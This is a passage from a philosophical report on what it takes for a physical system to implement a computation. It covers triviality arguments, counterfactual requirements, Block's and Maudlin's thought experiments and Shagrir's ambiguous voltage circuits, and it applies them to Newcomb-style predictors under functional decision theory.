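Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs have trivial implementations much like those Chalmers wanted to avoid. If so, dividing an automaton's state into separate parts doesn't make up for the lack of inputs. Chalmers had hoped it would, partly because of people who can think but can't sense or move. He has another way to account for such people, which is to treat stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex as an input, even if none is arriving.

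Brown also doubts that these automata are a model of computation in the usual sense. Since each part's next value may depend on the whole list in any way, such an automaton can perform any computation in a single step. Without further restrictions, these automata can even "compute" functions that no program can compute. We learn little about an algorithm from a rule that goes straight from question to answer. *Implementation and indeterminacy* (Brown 2004), an earlier version of the argument, adds that the automata are too loosely related to physical implementations. These are good reasons not to treat a combinatorial-state automaton as a description of how a computer works. They are weaker reasons not to use one to exclude rocks, because a rule that does everything in one step is easy to write down but very hard for a physical system to follow.

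The first of Sprevak's three complaints is related to Brown's. Chalmers says we can translate other kinds of computing machine into combinatorial-state automata, so that one account of implementation covers them all. Sprevak replies that a translation may preserve which function a machine computes but lose how it computes it. A Turing machine, for example, has a head that reads and writes symbols along a tape, and to get from square 1 to square 15,000 the head has to pass every square in between. After translation, the head and the squares are all entries in one list, and the automaton's rule can consult any entry directly. We could add conditions to restore what is missing, but other machines would need different ones. One of Sprevak's examples is MOSAIC, a model of how the brain controls movement, whose parts vary continuously and follow no common clock.

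He next asks what a mapping is. If a mapping relates physical states to mathematical ones, it seems that mathematical objects must exist. If mappings depend on minds, then so does computation, and we can't use computation to explain minds in non-mental terms. These are real questions for the metaphysics of computation, but they arise wherever scientists use mathematics to describe the world, and they don't support the claim that a rock computes.

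Finally, he objects that the account doesn't block the triviality arguments. We can turn any list into a single number by using its entries as powers of successive primes. The state 110 becomes 2¹ × 3¹ × 5⁰ = 6, and 101 becomes 2¹ × 3⁰ × 5¹ = 10. This gives an ordinary finite-state automaton with the same transitions. Writing states as lists therefore doesn't block the arguments unless the parts are physically independent. Chalmers agrees, so he assigns each part its own region of space.

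Sprevak argues that separate regions are neither necessary nor sufficient. They aren't necessary because a system could store several values in one place, as different electromagnetic frequencies or as pulses travelling through the same column of mercury. An ordinary computer also moves data around its memory while it runs. Chalmers had already raised the example of moving data, and accepted that a looser condition might be enough.

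To show that separate regions aren't sufficient, Sprevak picks several neighbouring regions inside an ordinary object. By Putnam's theorem, each region implements every automaton. If we label what happens at the borders as inputs and outputs passing between the regions, then together the regions seem to implement every combinatorial-state automaton.

This construction matches only the run that occurred. Sprevak says that extending it to satisfy strong conditionals "is not hard", but he doesn't show how, and it looks like the hardest step. To respond correctly to every state its neighbours might have been in, each region must either actually interact with them as the automaton's rule prescribes or store the ever-growing records that Chalmers described. Sprevak has shown that spatial separation isn't enough by itself, but not that a system of realistic size could meet all of Chalmers's conditions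 trivially.

He still thinks requiring independent parts is basically right. He proposes defining those parts by what they *represent*, which would make implementation depend on an account of representation.

### Copeland's ban on labels made after the fact

In *What is computation?*, Copeland (1996) approaches the problem through the choice of mapping. He says that to compute is to execute an algorithm, and that the difficulty is distinguishing standard models of a computation from nonstandard ones.

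In *Do Walls Compute After All?*, Scheutz explains that Copeland uses a *labelling scheme*, which picks out certain parts of an object and gives a method for finding each part's label at any time. The object computes a function if, under some labelling scheme, it fits a formal description of a computer and a program for that function.

Without further restrictions, Searle's wall passes this test, because we can run WordStar on a real computer, record the contents of each register at each step, and label parts of the wall to match. Copeland objects that all the computing took place outside the wall, that the labels apply only to the period of the recording, and that they don't show what the wall would have done otherwise. He therefore accepts only "honest" models, for which he gives two necessary conditions. First, "the labelling scheme must not be ex post facto", or constructed after the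 fact. Second, the model must make the appropriate counterfactuals true. He says either condition is enough to exclude the wall.

The ban on labels made after the fact directly addresses the trick behind the wall, but Chalmers's clock and dial satisfy it. The clock is predictable, so we can write out the entire table before it starts. The same mapping satisfies the counterfactual condition, so a clock with a dial still implements every inputless automaton under both conditions. This doesn't contradict Copeland, who claims only that the conditions are necessary, but it means that honesty must require more than these two conditions.

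Scheutz argues that these requirements fail even for automata with inputs. He treats an object's surface as its input and its interior as its internal state, and divides time into intervals short enough to fit any sequence of inputs. He labels the surface's condition during each interval, whatever it is, with the letter the automaton receives at that step, and the interior's condition during the next interval with the state the automaton should then enter. He concludes that, under this scheme, every ordinary open system is a model of every finite-state automaton.

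Scheutz argues that the labels aren't made after the fact, because his recipe covers every possible input. He says the counterfactual condition is "vacuously satisfied", because the labels apply only once we specify a particular sequence of inputs. He also doubts that we should impose the condition, since even a real computer stops working properly in a strong magnetic field.

This reply to the counterfactual condition isn't convincing. When his scheme is applied to the even-odd machine, the condition of the object's surface stands for a rather than b only because we say the machine is reading a. So we can't ask what the object would have done if it had received b. That question has an answer for a working parity-checker. The magnetic field example shows only that we need to restrict the conditionals to normal circumstances, which Chalmers allows.

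Scheutz's example is more effective against the ban on labels assigned after the fact, because his recipe is fixed in advance even though the labels are not. He thinks philosophers still need a better theory of implementation, but he doesn't think the example vindicates Searle.

### Which triviality results remain

The counterfactual requirement blocks Putnam's original theorem and Searle's wall, because an accidental match with one run is no longer enough. It does not block the result for inputless automata, since a system with a clock and a dial meets it. For automata with inputs and outputs, it rules out universal implementation, but a system with the right behaviour, an input memory and a dial still has every internal organization compatible with that behaviour. Using combinatorial-state automata rules out this weaker result too for systems of realistic size, provided we can say what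 makes their parts separate. Brown's objection leaves the inputless case in doubt.

None of these requirements makes computation rare. Campbell and Yang, in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, note that philosophers usually take the counterfactual account to imply that every deterministic physical system computes *some* function. This is much weaker than the claim that every system computes every function, and it allows real differences between a rock and a laptop.

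The result about input memories matters less to an FDT agent than to a functionalist. Two systems that make the same choice in every situation compute the same decision function, even if they work differently inside. But the agent still has to know what counts as a situation or a choice in a physical system. Sprevak argues that if any mapping of inputs and outputs is allowed, we can apply Putnam's construction to the object's boundary as well. If we instead require a particular physical kind of input, such as keystrokes, we exclude a copy of the agent that receives the same question by voice.

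## Recordings, replays and lookup tables

Because the counterfactual requirement covers transitions that a system never makes, two devices can go through the same physical states for an hour while only one of them runs the program. From 1981 onwards, philosophers described several imaginary machines that test whether this consequence is acceptable. Most of these philosophers were asking what it takes to have a mind, and their conclusions about minds don't always apply to implementation.

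### Block's conversation machine

Turing proposed that a judge should exchange typed messages with a machine and with a person, and that the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), objects that judges are too easily fooled. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk privately to his program, which imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. Block therefore gives the behaviourist a better definition, which leaves out the judge. A system has conversational intelligence if it is disposed to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be", including remarks that nobody actually makes.

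Block then describes a machine that satisfies the definition without being intelligent. Programmers write out every possible one-hour conversation in which the second speaker replies sensibly, and store them on tape. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge types again, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three messages so far, and so on until the hour is up.

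Nobody could build this machine. If the judge made thirty remarks in the hour and chose each from a million possibilities, the programmers would have to prepare for 10¹⁸⁰ sequences, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But if the machine is possible in principle and isn't intelligent, the definition is wrong. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He doesn't require the processing to resemble ours, and says it would be chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians just because their psychology worked differently.

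Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but thinks we can tell this from its linguistic behaviour, without looking at its internal processes. He compares the machine to a suitor who recites love poetry that someone else is whispering to him.

Block's machine meets the counterfactual requirement for replies, because it would have printed a suitable answer if the judge had typed something else. An intelligent speaker could compute the same function from conversations to replies, but the machine doesn't go through that speaker's steps. Its transcript also serves as one of Chalmers's input memories, so with a dial added the machine implements every finite-state automaton that gives those replies, including one that describes an intelligent speaker. Block's example is therefore another reason to think that finite-state automata describe minds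 too coarsely.

### Maudlin's Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, asks how little a machine could do while still running a program. His target is the theory that having an experience, such as a toothache, is a matter of running the right program on the right data. He argues that three claims can't all be true:

1. Any machine that runs a certain program on certain data has a toothache while it does so.
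2. Nothing has a toothache unless it is performing some nontrivial computation.
3. If two systems go through exactly the same physical activity during some period, they have the same experiences during it.

Anyone who holds the theory has to accept the first two. Maudlin calls the third the *supervenience thesis*. He defends it by pointing out that experiences happen at particular times, so an object that has no effect on a system during a toothache shouldn't be able to produce or stop the toothache.

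Maudlin first describes Klara, an ordinary computer that stores its data in a row of water troughs, each either full or empty. On the run that supposedly gives Klara a toothache, it visits the troughs in a definite order. Maudlin then describes a second machine, Olympia.

1. He rearranges the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them. If Klara visits one of them twice, he puts another trough at the later position and joins the two with a pipe, so that they are always both full or both empty.
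2. He replaces Klara with an arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying troughs exactly as Klara did on that run. The arm's movements don't depend on what the troughs contain.
3. He adds a float to each trough and latches it at the water level that the arm should find there. The arm releases the latch as it passes, so the float moves only if the level is wrong.
4. Beside each trough, he puts a complete copy of Klara, with a block of wood jamming its gears in the state that Klara was in at that point. A chain connects the block to the float. If the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, that copy of Klara takes over and the arm stops.

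After the second step, the machine merely replays one run. After the fourth, it would also do the right thing with any other data.

We can build a small Olympia for the even-odd machine from the beginning of the report, using the string a, b, a. A pointer replaces the arm and goes through the states the machine would enter on that string, whatever letters are on the tape.

| Position on the tape | Expected letter | Pointer's movement | State of the waiting copy |
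|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | Even to Odd | Even |
| 2 | b | Stays at Odd | Odd |
| 3 | a | Odd to Even | Odd |
| After the last letter | None | Stops | Even |

If the second letter is an a, the pointer alone would wrongly stay at Odd. But the unexpected letter starts the second copy, which goes from Odd to Even and reads the rest of the string. The last copy takes over if the string is longer than expected. We define the whole device's state as the pointer's state while the pointer is running, and as the running copy's state after that. Under this definition, the device follows the even-odd table for every string.

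With the expected data, no float moves and no chain pulls, so the only activity in Olympia is the arm moving and the latches releasing. The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache. The second implies that the arm alone would not, because without the copies it performs no interesting computation. But the activity is the same with or without the copies, so the third claim implies that the experience should be the same too.

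Maudlin gives two variations in which the change is much smaller. In one, he hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy. The metal never touches anything, but it would jam the gears if the wooden block came out, so Olympia no longer has the right counterfactuals and the toothache should end. In the other, the chains slowly rust over many runs until they would snap if a float pulled on them. From then on the toothache should be missing, though nothing else about the run has changed.

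A defender of the theory might say that a difference in what would have happened is a difference in physical activity. Maudlin replies that if we remove pins that the ball in a pinball machine never touches, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons, even though a different shot would now go differently. The defender could instead give up the supervenience thesis, but Maudlin thinks the consequences are hard to accept. Suppose a scan records the activity of every neuron in someone's brain over two periods, and the recordings match exactly. We would infer that the person had the same experience both times. Without the thesis, we would have to allow that the person might have been unconscious during the second period because someone had cut a connection that carried no signal in either period.

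None of this counts against the counterfactual requirement as an account of *implementation*. Maudlin's argument depends on Olympia running the program when the copies are in working order, since otherwise the first claim wouldn't apply to it. He accepts that an inert piece of metal can change which program a machine runs. This isn't strange, since whether a building has a working fire alarm also depends on wiring that carries no current unless there is a fire. But it does seem strange that an experience such as a toothache could depend on wiring of this kind.

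Maudlin admits that intelligence and understanding seem more like capacities than toothaches do, so computational accounts of them may be safer. But he argues that if Olympia solves a problem with the extra pieces of metal out of the way, and then again with them in place, the theory implies that it solved the problem intelligently the first time and stupidly the second. This is odd, but I think it is less damaging than the toothache case, because we can assess a performance partly by what we learn from it about how the system would have handled other problems.

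### Removing what a machine never uses

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, uses a similar idea to revive part of Putnam's argument. He begins with Turing's example of a three-position wheel that advances one position every second unless someone applies a brake. Each position has two possible successors if we don't know whether the brake is on, but if we know it will stay off, the wheel goes 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Once we fix the input in advance, a branching machine goes through a single sequence of states, and we can map the states of a counter or a rock onto that sequence as Putnam did.

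Chalmers would reply that the rock has only the trace of the computation. Bishop accepts this and claims only that every open system implements the trace. He then argues that a trace is enough for whatever experiences the original machine had.

Suppose a robot, R1, keeps looking at a red square and has a vivid experience of red because it runs the right program. We delete, one by one, the branching sequences of states that R1 never enters, until its remaining states follow one another in a fixed line. The states of a second robot, R2, also follow a fixed line, but R2 gets them from an open physical system under Putnam's mapping. If experience requires the right counterfactuals, R1 must lose its experience of red at some point during the deletions. Bishop finds it implausible that deleting a sequence the robot never uses could affect its experience, and concludes that R1 and R2 have the same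 experiences.

He modelled this on an argument by Chalmers, who imagined replacing a brain's neurons with silicon chips one at a time. Chalmers objects that the chips preserve the brain's functional organization, while the deletions destroy the robot's. By the end, the robot no longer responds to its input, like a clockwork toy. Bishop replies that this insensitivity to input can't matter. If the cable from R1's camera broke and left a red square permanently in its image memory, R1 would report red whatever was in front of it, but its program would run as before and its experience would presumably continue, like a hallucination.

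This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. With a broken camera cable, R1 is insensitive to the outside world, but its program would still respond differently if the image memory held a blue square. The pruned robot has lost that sensitivity too. Also, even after all the deletions, the robot is still a computer whose parts drive one another from state to state, whereas Putnam's mapping only labels the states of a rock. So we could agree that unused branches make no difference to experience and still deny that rocks have experiences. The deletions alone don't establish the conclusion of Bishop's *Dancing with Pixies*, that if any program produces consciousness, little conscious "pixies" are everywhere.

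We can apply the same procedure to the even-odd machine to see how it affects implementation. When the machine reads a, b, a, it uses three of the four lines in its table. It never uses the line that keeps it in Even when it reads a b. If we delete that line, the run is unchanged, but the machine no longer implements the whole table, because it would fail on any string beginning with b. In this case, it is not implausible that a deletion affects what the machine implements.

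Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to remove the conflict by changing the account of implementation. He says the problem is that consciousness depends on a system's activity, while computation seems to depend on structure that may be idle. On his account, computational activity depends only on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing, so the idle structure isn't needed. A system can also implement a program on some inputs but not others. The even-odd machine with a missing line still runs the program on the input a, b, a, much as a calculator with a broken 9 key can still add 2 and 3.

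Klein's proposal is about implementation, though he made it to protect a theory of consciousness. It still requires the computing material to be disposed to behave in the right way, but no longer requires every unused branch to be in place. In a later paper, *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), he accepts that Olympia computes but denies that it has the architecture of a Turing machine. He groups it with Turing's O-machines, which can consult an "oracle" that supplies an answer in one step. He classifies machines by where someone could intervene on their basic operations. A machine that merely reproduces a preset series of changes therefore belongs with the O-machines, even if it would have behaved like a Turing machine on other data.

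Some philosophers have proposed stricter conditions on implementation, under which conventional silicon computers fail to be conscious. Kersten and a co-author argue that several of these conditions get their appeal from intuitions about consciousness, and they criticize recent accounts of implementation for letting such intuitions decide what counts as a computation. A decision theorist has even less reason to tie computation to consciousness, because an agent can ask whether a predictor's forecast depends on its choice even if the predictor's machinery has no experiences.

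### Four predictors in Newcomb's problem

Suppose Newcomb's predictor has a description of the situation the agent will face. She might arrive at her forecast in any of four ways.

- She runs the agent's decision function on the description and waits for the output.
- She watches a film of an earlier run of the function on the same description. The film shows every internal state of the computer that ran it, and ends with its output.
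- She looks up the situation in a table. Someone compiled the table by running the function on each of twenty situations and writing down the results.
- She looks up the situation in a table that someone filled in by rolling dice. By luck, all twenty entries agree with the function.

The following verdicts are inferences from FDT's definitions, not claims that Yudkowsky and Soares make about these cases. The verdicts assume that a system implements a computation only if it satisfies the right counterfactuals.

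| Basis of the forecast | Goes through the function's steps? | Gives the right choice in all twenty situations? | Depends on the function's output? | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live run | Yes | Yes | Yes | One box |
| Film | No | No | Yes | One box |
| Compiled table | No | Yes | Yes | One box |
| Dice table | No | Yes | No | Both boxes |

The live run is an instance by any reasonable standard. The film is not, although it would be one on the simple mapping account, because its frames match the states of the original run in the right order. The film would show the same frames even if we gave the predictor a different description. Painting over a detail in one frame would not change the next, because the projector's motor advances the film whatever the frame shows. The film therefore fails Chalmers's test. It seems to fail Klein's more lenient test too, since nothing in the film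 is disposed to go from one state of the computation to the next.

The forecast still depends on the agent's decision function. If the function had returned "both boxes", the film would have shown a run ending in "both boxes", and the predictor would have left box B empty. An FDT agent who knows this compares $1,000,000 for one-boxing with $1,000 for two-boxing, just as it would if the predictor ran the function live. The predictor is like the scribe in Paris, who depends on a calculator without doing any arithmetic.

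The dependence doesn't have to be perfect either. If the film is so scratched that she reads the ending correctly only 50.1% of the time, one-boxing is worth $501,000 and two-boxing $500,000. But the agent's function must not have changed in the relevant way since the filming. If the agent has since adopted a different decision theory, the film shows the output of a function that the agent no longer runs, and may be a poor forecast of its choice.

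FDT's defenders have described dependence in ways that support this verdict. As quoted in *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that when an agent supposes that its function behaves differently, it must imagine that all *predictors* of the function predict differently. They don't limit this to predictors who run the function. *Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory*, an online essay defending FDT, proposes that decision theory is about which source code an agent should run. On this view, a prediction depends on the agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that would survive a different choice of code. The film and the compiled table pass this test if someone made them after the agent's code was in place, and the dice table fails it. A reviewer liked the test but called it imperfect because FDT should also apply to humans.

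Some defenders of one-boxing do rely on instances. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, an online dispute about the theory, includes a reply its supporters often give, that an agent can't be sure it isn't the predictor's simulation, and that if it is, choosing one box puts the million in place. With the film, this reply can appeal only to the original run, since that was when something worked out the answer. Showing the film a thousand times doesn't add a thousand places where the agent might be, unless a replay is conscious whenever the original was. Arguments like Bishop's would therefore matter to this defence, but not to the argument from dependence, which gives the same recommendation however often the predictor plays the film and whether or not anything is conscious.

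Each table is a small version of Block's machine. With someone to look up the entries, it gives the right choice in all twenty situations it covers, including those that never arise. If a decision function is just a mapping from situations to choices, both tables implement it over those situations, but if it also includes the steps by which the agent reaches a choice, neither does. Under either definition, the answer is the same for both tables because they could consist of the same marks on the same kind of paper.

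But only the first table depends on the agent's function. If the function had returned something else, whoever compiled that table would have written something else, but the dice would have fallen the same way. Let q be the agent's probability that the relevant entry in the dice table is "one box". One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000q dollars and two-boxing 1,000,000q + 1,000, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. The table happens to agree with the function, so the entry is "both boxes" and box B is empty.

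A table filled in by dice would match the function across twenty situations with two choices each about once in a million tries. If the predictor rolled dice for millions of tables and kept one that matched, the match would be unsurprising but not accidental. She would have to know the function's outputs to find that table, and if they had been different, she would have kept a different one. Her choice of table therefore depends on the agent, even though each table was generated by dice.

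The dice table causes the same problem as the rock for the lock-step rule in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. If the table is an implementation, the agent has to suppose that its choice affects how the dice fell. FDT's defenders could avoid this by counting only processes that go through the agent's own steps, but then two calculators that add by different methods would no longer count as implementing the same function. A better response is to ask *why* a process gives the same answers as the function. Two calculators agree because their designers built both to add, and the compiled table agrees because someone ran the function to fill it in. The dice table agrees only by chance, and an agent couldn't discover this by examining the table alone.

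## Systems that meet the requirements and still run several computations

Even if the requirements from the 1990s exclude the rock, they still allow circuits that run two computations at once. Shagrir described one in 2001, and much of the later debate has concerned similar cases. Nobody doubts that his circuit computes something, but it implements more than one computation, and nothing physical seems to single one out. This problem is called *computational indeterminacy*.

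### A circuit with three voltage ranges

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, while an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. Shagrir's circuit has two input wires and one output wire. We can call a voltage low if it is under 2.5 volts, middle if it is between 2.5 and 5, and high if it is above 5. The circuit then behaves like this:

| | Second input low | Second input middle | Second input high |
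|---|---|---|---|
| First input low | Low | Middle | Middle |
| First input middle | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| First input high | Middle | Middle | High |

On a narrow reading, only high voltages count as 1. The output is then 1 only when both inputs are, so the circuit is an AND gate. On a broad reading, middle voltages count as 1 too, and the circuit is an OR gate. For example, if the inputs are 7 volts and 1 volt, the output might be 3 volts. The inputs are 1 and 0 on both readings, but the output is 0 on the narrow reading and 1 on the broad one.

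Both readings satisfy the counterfactual requirement, because each is correct for every entry in the table, including entries for voltages that never arrive. The labels can be fixed before the run, and neither reading groups unrelated states together, as Putnam's did. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009 that an implementation should group only physically similar states and map separate variables to independent parts. Shagrir accepts both conditions and points out that both readings of his circuit satisfy them.

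Curtis-Trudel describes a simpler circuit, which outputs 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. It is an AND gate if 5 volts stands for 1, and an OR gate if 5 volts stands for 0. Both readings group the voltages in the same way and only swap the labels 0 and 1, so we could say that the circuit has one structure with two descriptions. We can't say the same of Shagrir's circuit, because 3 volts is grouped with 1 volt on one reading and with 7 volts on the other.

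Whole machines can share the ambiguity. Shagrir adds a second type of circuit, whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if either is low, and middle otherwise. It is an AND gate on both readings. If we alternate the two types in a chain of four, the chain performs AND four times on the narrow reading, and AND, OR, AND, OR on the broad one. Here is a run that starts with 7 volts:

| Gate | Voltage from previous gate | Other input | Output | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
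|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (second type) | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 AND 0 = 0 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
| 2 (first type) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |
| 3 (second type) | 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 AND 1 = 0 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
| 4 (first type) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 AND 0 = 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 |

Shagrir concludes that engineers could build a system that implements two complex combinatorial-state automata with equal numbers of gates and equal amounts of memory. Chalmers had introduced this type of automaton so that rocks would not count as implementing it. If implementing the right automaton were enough for a mind, one such system might have two minds, one seeing a red ball and the other a blue one. Shagrir admits he has no proof that this can happen.

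His construction has a limit that he doesn't discuss. Computers also need NOT gates, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, or other gates that do the same job. Suppose a NOT gate receives 3 volts. On the narrow reading the input is 0, so the output must be above 5 volts. On the broad reading the input is 1, so the output must be below 2.5 volts. No circuit can therefore be a NOT gate on both readings. Shagrir also gives an example of a circuit that is supposed to be an XOR gate (1 if exactly one input is 1) on the narrow reading and a NAND gate (0 only if both inputs are 1) on the broad one. It fails for a similar reason. With 3 volts on both input wires, its output is in the middle range, so on the broad reading two 1s give 1 instead of 0.

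A fourth range would remove the limit. The four ranges could stand for the digit pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and engineers could design circuits that process the first and second digits independently. But then one of the readings has to group the lowest range with the third and skip the second. The wire is also plainly carrying two digits, which makes the machine look like an ordinary computer running two programs. Chalmers had already said that a powerful computer running two AI programs might have two minds, which didn't trouble him. Shagrir finds multiple minds more worrying, partly because the extra ones would be deluded and would have no effect on what the system does. The circuits show that one process can support two good readings, but not that three voltage ranges are enough for two unrelated programs of any complexity.

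### How many computations the requirement leaves

The counterfactual requirement excludes nearly all computations, but it leaves more than one. Take the light switch from the beginning of the report. A machine with two states and two inputs has a table with four entries, and each entry can be either state, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible tables. If we could choose what a press does, the switch could match any of them. But a press flips the switch and a second without a press doesn't, so we can choose only the names of the states and inputs. Exchanging the names of the states gives the same table. Exchanging the input letters gives a table in which b changes the state and a does not, so the switch implements two of the sixteen tables.

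For n states and k inputs there are n to the power nk possible tables, but only n! × k! ways to assign the names once we have fixed the physical states and inputs. The share that one system can implement shrinks very quickly:

| States | Inputs | Possible tables | Ways to assign names | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 1 in 4 |
| 8 | 2 | About 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 80,640 | About 3 in 10 billion |
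| 20 | 2 | About 1.1 × 10⁵² | About 4.9 × 10¹⁸ | About 4 in 10³⁴ |

This is a good answer to the charge that the requirement accomplishes nothing. It won't satisfy anyone who thinks a system must run only one computation, because 80,640 is still a large number, even though it is a tiny share of the possibilities. But most of the 80,640 differ only in names, and a theory that distinguishes computations by their structure can treat those as one.

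The count also assumes that we already know which physical states to count. Shagrir's circuit is ambiguous because we can draw the line at 2.5 volts or at 5, and we could divide a continuous quantity at infinitely many other points. Christopher Moore showed in 1990 that, with a fine enough grouping of states, one idealized particle bouncing between mirrors can run any program. As Shagrir reports, Moore embedded a universal Turing machine in the particle's motion, using the binary digits of its position as the tape.

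### Asking the environment

Hemmo and Shenker call a weaker successor to Putnam's result the *multiple-computations theorem*. According to the theorem, some systems complex enough to compute run more than one computation during a single physical process, even under the stricter accounts of implementation. They argue that the theorem belongs to statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that relates a system's exact state to coarser quantities such as temperature.

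A gas in one exact state has a volume, a temperature and countless other coarse properties, and each property gives a different way to sort exact states into groups. A computer's exact states can also be grouped in many ways. Engineers usually choose which groups will count as 1 and 0 and then build a device whose changes fit them, whereas Putnam started with an object's changes and then chose groups that made them fit a computation. According to Hemmo and Shenker, the laws of physics don't favour one grouping over another in either case.

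Physics supplies many groupings, but a second grouping doesn't necessarily give a second genuine computation. To show that it can, Hemmo and Shenker rely on constructed examples, including Shagrir's. Their theorem is best understood as a claim that systems with more than one genuine computation exist, which the three-range circuit is enough to establish.

*Computational externalism* is the view that a system's interaction with its environment determines which computation it performs. For example, if we connect the output of Shagrir's circuit to a lamp that lights above 5 volts, the lamp responds to the AND gate but not the OR gate. Hemmo and Shenker object that the environment interacts with a system in several ways at once. We could connect a buzzer that sounds above 2.5 volts to the same wire, and it would respond to the OR gate. We would then need a reason to prefer the lamp to the buzzer,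 and if we look for that reason in a third device, the same difficulty arises. Even when a person watches the lamp, different properties of the person's brain correlate with different properties of the circuit.

Hemmo and Shenker stop this regress by identifying each type of mental state with a type of physical state in the brain. On their view, one coarse property of an observer's brain is identical to the observer's experience, and the computation that correlates with it is the one the observer sees the laptop perform. This picks out one computation, but it rules out the idea that silicon and neurons could have the same kind of mental state, which was the main attraction of functionalism. It also makes computation secondary in explaining the mind. The regress matters less to people with narrower questions, such as when the lamp will light. They need the narrow reading, whatever else is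 attached to the wire.

### Converters

Another way to use the environment is to require particular physical inputs and outputs. Schweizer borrows Godfrey-Smith's example of a vending machine that must take real coins and dispense real cans of Coca-Cola. A bucket of water does not implement this machine, however we label its molecules.

Godfrey-Smith argued in the same 2009 paper that this gives functionalists less than they might hope, because suitable converters could connect an unlikely system to the required inputs and outputs. One device could turn each keystroke into a particular disturbance of the water in the bucket, and another could turn the resulting motions into letters on a screen. With the right pair of converters, the bucket would answer questions as a person does. The bucket, like Putnam's rock, would then seem to have lacked only input and output devices.

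How much the argument proves depends on which part of the system does the computing. Suppose we use the bucket to run the even-odd machine, and the water settles into a different pattern for every string of letters. The output converter has to recognize each pattern and display the right answer. For strings of thirty letters it needs more than a billion entries, whereas the machine's own table has four lines. Such a converter is another version of Block's conversation machine, and the water only records what people typed. Schweizer makes a similar point about Searle's wall. We could interpret the radiation it emits as sentences, but the interpreter would then be doing the real cognitive work.

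So a defender of stricter implementation can answer that the bucket runs the computation only together with its converters. This answer requires a principled way to divide a system from its converters. The rule can't be that converters do no computing, because our eyes and ears also process signals before the brain receives them. One natural proposal is to limit how complicated the converters may be, which makes simplicity a constraint.

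### Function, meaning and information

These requirements don't determine whether the voltage circuit computes AND or OR, because neither reading needs a complicated converter. Several philosophers have proposed further conditions that might settle the question.

Scheutz suggested comparing a computation with the most detailed automaton that a system implements under a given grouping of its states. For Shagrir's circuit, this is a gate with three values, one for each range. If the circuit ran only this gate, it would be neither an AND gate nor an OR gate, but Scheutz allows a system to implement simpler automata as well. Shagrir thinks it would be ad hoc to tie minds to the most detailed automaton, because a person could then stop counting as having a mind if we discovered that some of her neurons had three stable states instead of two. The choice of ranges would still depend on the physical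 theory we used to describe the circuit.

Gualtiero Piccinini's *mechanistic account* holds that a computing system is a mechanism with the function of processing its states according to a rule. To find the function, we look at how the mechanism interacts with its context, such as a computer's keyboard and display or an animal's sensory receptors and muscle fibres. If the circuit controls a robot's arm that moves whenever the output exceeds 2.5 volts, the circuit has the function of an OR gate.

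Shagrir replies that the arm's movement can be ambiguous too. Suppose low voltages leave the arm still, middle voltages move it slowly and high voltages move it fast. We can count both slow and fast movement as 1, or only fast movement, so the circuit again computes two different gates. Piccinini could specify the movement physically, but then a robot with a metal arm and a human with a biological one could never perform the same computation. Shagrir's reply is weaker if the arm has a purpose. If engineers built it to brush away insects and only fast movement does so, counting only fast movement as 1 describes what the circuit is for. On the mechanistic account, the circuit then performs one computation, but which one depends on a fact about design, history or present usefulness. A circuit with two uses would still run two computations, and a circuit that formed by accident and was useful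 to nobody might run none.

In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir favours a *semantic view*, on which what a system computes depends partly on what its states represent. Suppose an animal has two eyes with one of these circuits between them. If middle and high voltages both represent light, the circuit computes whether either eye sees light. If only high voltages do, it computes whether both eyes see it. On this view, the circuit performs a single computation whenever the content is definite. But the view requires facts about content that don't themselves come from computation, which a functionalist who hoped to explain meaning by computation can't accept.

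On this view, physically identical devices can also run different computations. Curtis-Trudel mentions a case in which two machines with the same causal structure compute different numerical functions because they belong to communities that use different numerals. If so, an FDT agent couldn't recognize its instances by examining their circuits alone.

In *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), Neal Anderson and Piccinini propose a *robust mapping account*, which adds to the mapping a principle of *physical-computational equivalence*. Under this principle, as a system changes, its physical states must carry exactly as much information about the computation as the computational states they map to. This excludes the roll of paper that Chalmers's input memory allowed to pass as the even-odd machine. Rolls with "ab" and "ba" on them both map to Odd, but anyone who reads the roll can tell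 which states came earlier, and the state Odd doesn't contain that information.

If we apply the principle strictly to the three ranges, it seems to exclude both readings of the voltage circuit too. On the broad reading, an output of 1 means that at least one input was 1, but a high voltage shows that both were. On the narrow reading, an output of 0 means that at least one input was 0, but a low voltage shows that both were. The three-valued gate's output voltage carries no such extra information about the inputs, so the principle appears to favour that reading. This is an inference from the principle, not a conclusion that Anderson and Piccinini state. Applying the principle this strictly is also awkward for ordinary chips, because their exact output voltages may carry faint traces of their inputs. We have to decide which differences to ignore, and it isn't obvious that physics alone can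 settle that.

### Choosing a description for a purpose

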